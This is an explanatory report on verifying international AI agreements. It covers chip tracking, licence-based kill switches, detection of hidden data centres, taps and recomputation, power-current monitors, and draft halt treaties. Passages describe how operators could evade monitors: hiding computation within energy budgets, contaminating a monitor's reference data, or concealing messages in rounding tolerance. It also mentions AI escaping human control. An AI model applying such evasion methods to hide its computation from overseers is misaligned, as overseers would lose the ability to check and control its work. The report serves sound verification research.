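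Nvidia long resisted mandatory tracking. On 30 November 2026, shortly before Congress was due to question its chief executive, the company said it would require specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the chips in use, and the providers most likely to cooperate are probably not the ones that smuggle chips.

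The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The American chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

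### Chips that need permission to run

Location checks show only where a chip is. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security have also studied chips that would need permission to keep working. Under "offline licensing", the manufacturer or a regulator would issue a signed digital licence for a set period or amount of computation. The chip would check the signature, count its own use, and slow down or stop when the licence ran out.

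Such a licence would be a stronger form of enforcement than any in the historical cases. If the regulator decided not to renew a chip's 30-day licence, the chip would stop working within 30 days, without a vote on sanctions or a military strike. The regulator would not need to find the chip, so one smuggled to Shenzhen would also stop working unless the smuggler could defeat the lock.

The power to disable AI chips would also be dangerous if misused, because hospitals, banks and armed forces may come to depend on them. Whoever issued the licences could threaten to shut down an ally's economy in a tariff dispute, or an exiled newspaper's servers at a dictator's request. Someone who stole the signing key could unlock every smuggled chip, and someone who sabotaged the licensing server could stop all the licensed ones. Short licences make enforcement faster but leave less time to fix such a failure,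 so a ten-day outage would stop every chip if licences lasted only a week.

Sharing control among several countries would reduce the problem but could not remove it. If five governments each hold a key and a licence needs all five signatures, any one of them can shut down the others. If a licence needs only one signature, any government can keep a guilty ally running. Requiring three signatures means that three governments must agree before they can either license a violator or cut off an innocent country. The choice of governments then matters more than the cryptography, because three close allies among the five could control the licences without the other two.

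Designers could also limit the switch to slowing the connections between chips. This would hinder large training runs, which need fast connections between thousands of chips, while leaving each chip able to run a hospital's software. The regulator would have less power to coerce, but the switch would not stop a forbidden model already running on a few servers.

### The back-door dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "back-door" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said that American legislators had called for exported chips to include tracking, and that American experts had claimed Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It published no technical evidence of a back door at the time.

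Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back doors or kill switches. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose such features, because foreign customers would not want a chip that the American government could turn off.

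The legislators' main answer is that a location check is not a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch. But China's suspicion had some basis, since Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in May 2025 that he also wanted chips that would not start up without the right licence. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

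Beijing had a commercial motive, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it later restricted imports of the H20. Still, any government could reasonably refuse a rival's chip if it could not rule out a hidden switch. This makes the switch a weaker enforcement tool, because it only works on countries that keep buying the chips.

Nvidia's new tracking software is somewhat easier to trust. The part that runs on customers' servers is open source and can only read data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), so outsiders can check that it contains no off switch. But it sends the data to a service run by Nvidia, and its code does not show what the chip's built-in software can do. If China accepted tracking under an agreement, it would probably want its own engineers to examine both, and several countries to own the landmark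 servers.

### How much power would a hidden data centre use?

Export controls can keep chips from a country, but enforcing an agreement would also require detecting chips that a member had hidden. A large cluster is hard to hide mainly because it uses so much electricity. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The table compares the power needs of three clusters and the time each would take to perform 10^27 FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan. It assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

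| Chips | Power | A similar load | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1 MW | A medium-sized hospital | 42 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | A cement plant making about 1.1 million tonnes a year | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | A small aluminium smelter making about 90,000 tonnes a year | 116 days |

Real training runs would take at least twice as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Newer chips would do the same work with perhaps a third less electricity. Even so, a government that wanted to pass the limit within a year would need a site that used as much electricity as a smelter. A 10,000-chip site would be much easier to disguise, but the run would take years unless better algorithms had reduced the amount of computation needed.

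### Looking for it from outside

Satellite images can show a large building going up, with its substation, backup generators and rows of cooling units, so they work well for finding sites that nobody has tried to disguise. They don't show whether the building holds AI chips, ordinary web servers or bitcoin miners. A government could also hide the chips underground or in an old factory that already has a strong power supply.

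Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use becomes heat, which infrared sensors can detect as a warm roof or a plume of warm water. A supposedly empty warehouse that gives off 140 MW of heat would look suspicious, but a data centre would be much less obvious next to another source of heat. A coal plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity releases about 1,600 MW as waste heat, so a 140 MW data centre beside it would add less than a tenth to that heat.

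Grid records could reveal a load that hardly varies between day and night, but the suspected government may own the grid and write the records. National totals would not reveal a 140 MW load, which is only about one part in 8,000 of China's average electricity use. A site with its own gas turbines would not appear in grid records, though its pipeline might be noticed. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their power use and their chip imports. Officials could then compare the two.

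### Following the chips and the people

Purchase records can expose a project before anybody switches it on. Few factories make advanced chips, so an agreement could register every new chip and track each sale. But a register that started today would miss the chips already smuggled. By Epoch AI's central estimate, there are enough of these for six sites of 100,000 H100s each, although their owners are scattered across China and some of the chips will have broken down. A register of foreign sales would also miss chips made in China. Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to estimates cited by Feith of the Hudson Institute. Each B300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so even the low figure would be enough for one site of that size.

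Whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors can't, such as the purpose of a building. A large project needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might talk. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards might persuade an employee of a trading company in Singapore, but they would be less persuasive to an engineer on a secret military project, whose family could go to prison. Informants can also lie. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile germ laboratories, which the American government cited in its case for invading Iraq.

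Inspectors could settle many of these doubts by counting the chips and checking their identities electronically, which would have exposed the dummy servers sooner than reading their stickers. But inspectors need to know where to go, and the host may delay them. The chemical weapons treaty can leave a host about five days to prepare. In that time, lorries could remove ten thousand chips, which fit in about 1,250 servers. The transformers and cooling plant would still be there, and the host would have to explain what they were for.

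A hidden site is therefore most likely to be found through a combination of clues, such as a missing shipment that leads analysts to look again at a warm warehouse. A site the size of a smelter is much more likely to be found than one the size of a cement plant. A government might be even more likely to avoid detection if it hid a forbidden run inside a declared data centre. The building, power use and chip purchases would look normal there, and only checks on the computation could expose the run.

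## Checking what declared data centres compute without learning their secrets

Satellites and spies reveal too little about what a declared data centre computes, as Harack and colleagues point out, so a verifier needs the operator's cooperation. Reading the operator's records would be the simplest method, but no government would hand them to a rival because they contain model weights, training methods and customers' private conversations. Managed access, which lets a chemical company cover its equipment during inspections, is not enough because the host of a data centre would want to cover what the inspectors came to check.

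Engineers are therefore designing systems that check one narrow fact, such as whether a declared piece of work happened, and reveal nothing else. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out a detailed design that combines network taps with recomputation. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published the design as a draft to invite criticism, and nobody has built all of it yet.

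### From sealed record to verdict

Suppose that a Chinese data centre is the prover and the United States is the verifier (under a real agreement each would also play the other role). A customer sends a question to an AI model, and the chips produce an answer. The check then works as follows:

1. Network taps sit on the cables between the chips and the outside world. They copy all the traffic and turn each batch of it into a hash, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
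2. The hashes go to both sides, and both keep them. The prover also keeps the data, along with a log of what each stretch of traffic was. It has now committed itself, because it cannot alter the data later without breaking the match.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover feeds the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre, together with the details needed to repeat the work.
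5. The room holds at least three sets of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the work and tests whether it complied with the agreement.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result goes to both sides, which might be no more than the hashes of any suspicious records.

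If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the two sides would have to investigate whether the cause was a false record or a technical fault. If the computers give different results from one another, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The verifier relies on the taps, although they handle the prover's secrets. To stop a tap from sending those secrets abroad, a glass splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap transmits. The prover calculates the same hashes and would notice anything extra. The prover's equipment then re-sends the signal to remove any message the tap might have hidden in its timing or in the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover passed on the hashes unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya,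 Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a device in detail and estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are little more than fused strands of glass, which either side can examine under a microscope. It is much harder to check that a processor has not been tampered with. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip in ways that an electron microscope would almost certainly miss. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

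Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are complex. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device sends the inputs to an untrusted fast chip but withholds the prover's claimed answer. The trusted device then compares that answer with the chip's. A sabotaged chip could still return a wrong result, but it could not fake a match because it never receives the claimed answer.

### How many checks are enough

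Rerunning everything would take a second data centre about as large as the first, so the verifier takes a sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a hundred million records as for a hundred thousand.

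The checks also take little computing. Assume that the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token (a short piece of text), with two operations per weight, and that a typical request involves 6,000 tokens. Rerunning 300 requests then takes about 3.6 × 10^17 operations, which one chip could do in about six minutes at the speed assumed in earlier examples.

The cumulative chance of detection also grows each month, because each month's checks are a new random sample. If 1% of the records are false every month, 50 checks a month give about a 40% chance of detection in the first month and 95% within six months.

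Sampling works best against violations that use a lot of compute. Suppose the operator of a 10,000-chip data centre put 750 of the chips on a forbidden run and invented records to account for their time. About 7.5% of the records would be false, and 40 checks would have a 96% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% of the records were false, 300 checks would have a 26% chance, and the verifier would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. A single forbidden request among a hundred million would almost certainly go undetected. Cankaya considers the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, partly because the record may be accurate and somebody has to judge what the request was for.

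### Why the rerun must match to the last bit

All these figures depend on a rerun reliably exposing a false record. But even an honest rerun can produce slightly different numbers, because computers round their results and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same again, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. An AI chip divides long sums among many small circuits, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together (the batch size).

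If the verifier accepts small differences, an operator could hide messages or extra work within the tolerance and blame any mismatch on rounding. Statistical tests can limit how much an operator hides this way but can't prevent it entirely.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, weights, software, division of work among chips and batch size were all the same. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the operator needs to record just one extra number at each step. An earlier method, which forced the chips to give the same result at any batch size, made them about 20% slower.

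The verifier does not need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In tests on a small open model called Qwen3-4B, it reproduced the chips' results exactly, including 71 million intermediate values in one part of the model. A state that could not buy Nvidia chips, or did not trust them, could still check work done on them. The rounding errors are also evidence of which hardware and software produced a result.

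Some compressed models are an exception because they use a type of addition whose order is truly unpredictable. An agreement would have to ban that type of addition or tolerate mismatches. The program also does not yet handle "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most frontier models. Repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched exactly, so this limitation looks like unfinished engineering rather than a basic obstacle.

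A more serious gap is that Cankaya tested only inference, whereas most proposed agreements would limit training. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order in more places than inference software does. Predictable alternatives exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. But nobody has yet shown an exact rerun of frontier training on another state's machines.

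Checks on inference can still make secret training harder. In Cankaya's design, inference chips sit in sealed units of a few hundred, with taps on every cable in or out. A unit that small would need decades to reach 10^27 FLOP, and linking many units would send heavy traffic through the taps. A declared training cluster is harder to monitor, because it needs either one boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its much faster internal cables. Engineers are still testing whether such taps are practical.

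### Work that leaves no record

A rerun can prove that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. The taps make hidden work less useful, since its results have to leave the building. Cankaya also proposes filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it back at short notice, which would show that the memory had no room for anything else.

Data might also leave by routes other than the cables, such as radio signals. Cankaya does not think anyone can block such leaks completely, and aims to keep them below about a kilobit per second. At that speed, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to get out, but a page of text would take less than a minute. The limit is therefore much better at preventing someone from exporting a secretly trained model than from exporting an answer.

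Sensors on the power supply offer a separate check, because their readings do not pass through the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a monitoring program only on permitted work (two stages of inference, and idling), and it flagged anything else. Earlier studies instead built programs to recognise AI training. These were 97–98% accurate in ordinary tests, but in one study detection fell to 43% against a disguise that was not in the program's training data.

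Kimpson's monitor detected at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day, 188 episodes of training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, took place during declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began, so only the other 141 are evidence that the monitor raises a new alarm when training starts.

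The result is impressive for a sensor that has no access to the data, but it comes from one chip running a very small model of 168 million weights, while frontier training uses thousands of chips. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a government could keep adjusting its own until one worked.

### One alarm in 8.8 hours

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day, which is more than any inspectorate could send people to investigate.

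The true rate could be very different, because one false alarm is too few to measure it precisely. If false alarms occur independently at a steady average rate, a monitor that averaged only 0.025 alarms per 8.8 hours would still have about a 2.5% chance of raising at least one in that time, and a monitor that averaged 5.6 would have about the same chance of raising no more than one. The 95% confidence interval for 100,000 chips therefore runs from about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour.

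Even this range applies mostly to idle chips. The false alarm occurred during the test's 8.35 hours of idling, and there were none during its only 28 minutes of declared inference. Kimpson calculates that this result is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip during inference. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour. False alarms might also come in bursts, for example if a software update changed the current in every chip at once.

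Recomputation could deal with many of the alarms automatically. If rerunning the declared work on the same type of chip reproduced the odd signal, no inspector would need to visit. Rerunning ten seconds of work for each of 11,000 alarms an hour would keep about 31 chips busy. For 630,000 alarms an hour, it would take about 1,750 chips, still less than 2% of those being monitored. Recomputation would not help with a chip that was supposed to be idle, because there would be nothing to rerun.

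Kimpson also stresses that an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake. Cankaya sees a similar problem with reruns that don't match. If governments treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they routinely excuse faults, cheats can claim that their violations were faults. Nuclear inspectors face this choice whenever a plant's measured plutonium doesn't match its records, and they have agreed procedures for asking further questions. An AI agreement would need similar procedures in place before the first alarm.

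### When silence proves nothing

The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the reference leaves out something the operator has declared, the monitor usually makes the fault obvious by raising false alarms. In one test, the reference did not include idling, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

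However, if an operator secretly runs training while the verifier makes the recordings, the monitor may come to classify that training as normal. It would then miss hidden training but raise no alarms on declared work, so to the verifier it would look like a monitor that was working well. In Kimpson's tests, even a small amount of contamination made the monitor miss some disguised training.

The verifier should therefore supervise the recordings and spread them over several days, since a monitor using a reference from a single short session wrongly flagged 29% of one type of inference on other days. Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training. Those tests have to include training that closely resembles permitted work, because a damaged monitor may still catch more obvious training.

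### What a power meter cannot rule out

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operator could hide more computation than a data centre's entire declared capacity if the verifier knew only the total energy used and the number format of the declared work.

The reason is that the energy cost of an operation varies. On the Nvidia A100 chips they measured, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. A given electricity bill could therefore pay for a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work. Even when the verifier knows the format, the cost can vary by a factor of two. As a share of the machine's capacity, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of

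h(r₁ − r₀)/c + b and (1 − h)g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and c is the lowest energy use of a hidden one. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and g is the number of hidden operations that fit into the time of one declared operation. The first expression is the limit set by energy and the second is the limit set by time.

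The measurements gave r₁ = 2.19, r₀ = 1.10 and c = 0.51 picojoules, with b at about 0.26 and g at 2. The worst case is h = 0.42, where both expressions come to about 1.16. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 0.42.

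To lower the limit on hidden work to 0.059, the verifier would have to rerun the declared work to measure its energy use, know the chip's clock speed, know that the chip was already warmed up, and assume that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads in the study. No method of observing the clock speed is ready to deploy, and without knowing that speed the limit stays at about 1. The measurements covered only single chips, but if the 0.059 figure held for a data centre with 10,000 chips, it would still leave room for about 590 chips' worth of hidden work.

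The current monitor caught every hidden episode, but under easier conditions than the energy calculation assumes. It used the pattern of the current from moment to moment, whereas the calculation uses only total energy, and it faced a fixed set of disguises rather than an operator who makes the best possible choices. A determined government would probably hide its computing better than the disguises in the experiment did, but not as well as the theoretical limit allows. Power sensors look useful as a warning system but too weak to serve as the only check.

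### Six layers, and how soon they could work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several checks together. Its design has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log a chip's activity for confidential analysis | Some are common, but not yet secure against a hostile state | States may have to replace existing chips |
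| Network taps | Compare traffic with the declared work | Need development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the compute used | Need development | Need separate trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
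| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the host's help | Already in use for other treaties | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Using several layers of verification helps more when the layers fail independently. Three independent checks that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation have an 87.5% chance together. But a government that can frighten engineers out of reporting a violation can probably also coach them for interviews, so those two layers may fail together. The taps and power sensors are less likely to fail for the same reason as checks that rely on staff, which is a good reason to develop them even though whistleblower programmes could start sooner.

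Harack and colleagues compare how verifiable different kinds of agreement are. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, since its members normally see how the project uses what they contribute. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They rate a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as only a "maybe" after the same five years.

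The two teams therefore agree that the technical tools are promising but not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to evade the technical layers until research advances substantially. The teams' agreement counts for slightly less because the policy researcher Miles Brundage worked on both reports.

They differ more on how much a verifier would have to watch. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need checks too. If that assumption is right, the equipment would have to be cheap and easy to install in large numbers.

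Cankaya's targets are more ambitious. The system should use existing technology and take weeks or months to install. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $1 billion of hardware, that means less than $100 million, and ideally less than $10 million. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would insist on these requirements, but nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet them. The targets are compatible with the five-year estimate, since a device that takes years to develop and test may take only weeks to install.

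The pilots are still small. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a trial system with taps and recomputation on one rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which makes the trial more informative than a demonstration by the manufacturer. But a trial on a few racks can't show how often taps would break or raise false alarms across 100,000 chips.

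None of this equipment would find an undeclared data centre, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave outside their design. When a version of the main design was posted for public comment as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the scheme would also need chip tracking that both sides trust.

### What each side still learns

The verifier receives a steady stream of hashes and a verdict on each sample. It can't read the data, but the number of hashes would probably show how busy the data centre is. Daley warns that harmless-looking totals can reveal the timing of experiments, and this applies to hash counts too. The prover can also label its records, for example as answers to customers or file downloads, which helps the verifier choose useful samples but reveals more about the business.

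The prover learns which records the verifier chose. A random choice reveals nothing, but a choice based on a spy's tip might expose the spy. Challenge inspections carry the same risk.

A dishonest verifier would have more to gain from the sealed room, where its computers handle the prover's secrets. Even a single deliberate fault could send one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question about what the computers had found. Cankaya considers a leak of even a few bits potentially serious, and therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate. The room might need only three racks of computers, so the prover could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

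Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for the room. They show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it, so the verifier's computers would never handle those data. But the proofs are still slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights, so 300 proofs would take one chip about 67 hours. The proofs also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to make them reproduce the exact rounding of an AI chip.

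### A check without a central monitor

Cankaya's splitters would send both sides the same output, making it much harder for one government to withhold results, as the NSA did from UNSCOM in Iraq. The verifier could not take extra information through the official channel, and the prover could not alter a verdict in transit. A government that captured an international headquarters would gain little, because the data would not be held there.

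One weakness of the arrangement is that a verdict needs the agreement of all the computers, so a guilty prover could make its own computer reject every unwelcome result. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, but the verifier might then have only a suspicion instead of proof. The system also still requires trust in people, because guards and technicians would enter the building and some might be spies, as some of UNSCOM's inspectors were. Cankaya suggests that the prover could insist on teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another.

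It also favours countries that make their own chips. Under Cankaya's rule, neither side should trust a processor it did not manufacture and assemble at home. The United States and China could follow this rule, at least for the small trusted devices. Most other countries would have to rely on equipment from an ally, which weakens the promise that nobody needs to trust anyone else's machines.

Customers have the least protection. The design treats a government and its companies as a single party, so nobody in the sealed room represents the people whose conversations the computers read. Cankaya wants records detailed enough to check almost any rule, such as a ban on secret influence campaigns. To enforce that ban, software would have to read what people asked the model and judge their purpose. If both governments had to approve the software, neither could use it to spy on the other, but they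 could still agree to use it to search for political dissent.

The stored data would be tempting even without such an agreement. Cankaya and colleagues note that AI services often wrap each token of an answer in about 200 bytes of formatting. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day might therefore have to keep up to 200 terabytes of records a day, and the host's own police could search them without the verifier knowing. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to very large uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. An agreement that limited only training could also avoid using software to judge customers' conversations, and could let companies delete the conversations much sooner. But the verifier could then no longer recheck old records with better software.

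## Draft deals to halt or slow AI, and deterrence by sabotage

Finding a hidden training run achieves little unless somebody is willing and able to stop it. Three detailed proposals differ on who that should be. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would jointly run a worldwide halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the two countries to slow AI development together and to be able to destroy each other's newest chips. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states, without a treaty or an agency, to sabotage any AI project that threatens them. All three are mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task.

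### Sixteen chips and a ban on research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to halt AI progress until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. They believe AI built with current methods could escape human control and kill everyone, and argue that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

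Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. The draft would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any existing model. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors the code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people could keep using those.

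The draft's chip rules are meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

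Scher and colleagues think finding sites with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult. A government could exploit this by spreading 1,600 chips over 100 sites. If the chips could train one model together without losing speed, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids splitting clusters this way and bans research into training methods that would make scattered sites more useful.

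The other research bans cover better AI chips and methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 a little over four years from now, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without asking permission.

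Enforcing these bans would mean watching people as well as machines. Members would have to punish forbidden research and could not fund, teach or publish it. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. They say that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

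A government could easily misuse a register of AI researchers, for example by accusing a critic of forbidden research, as some governments now report critics to INTERPOL for fraud. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse and suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control to limit it. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the first superintelligence. That may justify accepting some risk of abuse, though dissidents who work in machine learning would be the ones exposed to it.

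### A council with two votes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would need both votes. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Neither country alone could dismiss the director-general, which is better protection than Bustani had at the OPCW.

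Other states would have no vote, even on amendments, unless the Council admitted them. They would join mainly because membership would let them own AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the IAEA. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. If Beijing agreed, a similar arrangement would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

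A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea had no such duty when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But making a nuclear-armed state carry out this duty would be harder than writing it into a treaty.

The draft sets out these steps from a first inquiry to the use of force:

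1. A member that suspects another asks for an explanation. The suspect must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
2. The Council may order a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
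4. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

This is much faster than the chemical weapons procedure. But a chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it, whereas this one would need the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.

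The rules for using force are looser than those for inspections. Any member with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project could take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, and in an emergency it could skip sanctions and diplomacy. The member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

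The draft bases these attacks on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. A country outside the agreement would probably reply that it had attacked nobody and had never accepted the rules. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents, but caution that precedents show only that governments can carry out such attacks, not that the attacks work. Both examples are discouraging because inspectors lost access to the sites they had been monitoring.

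### Plan A: a slower race in public

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. Its new scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5–20%.

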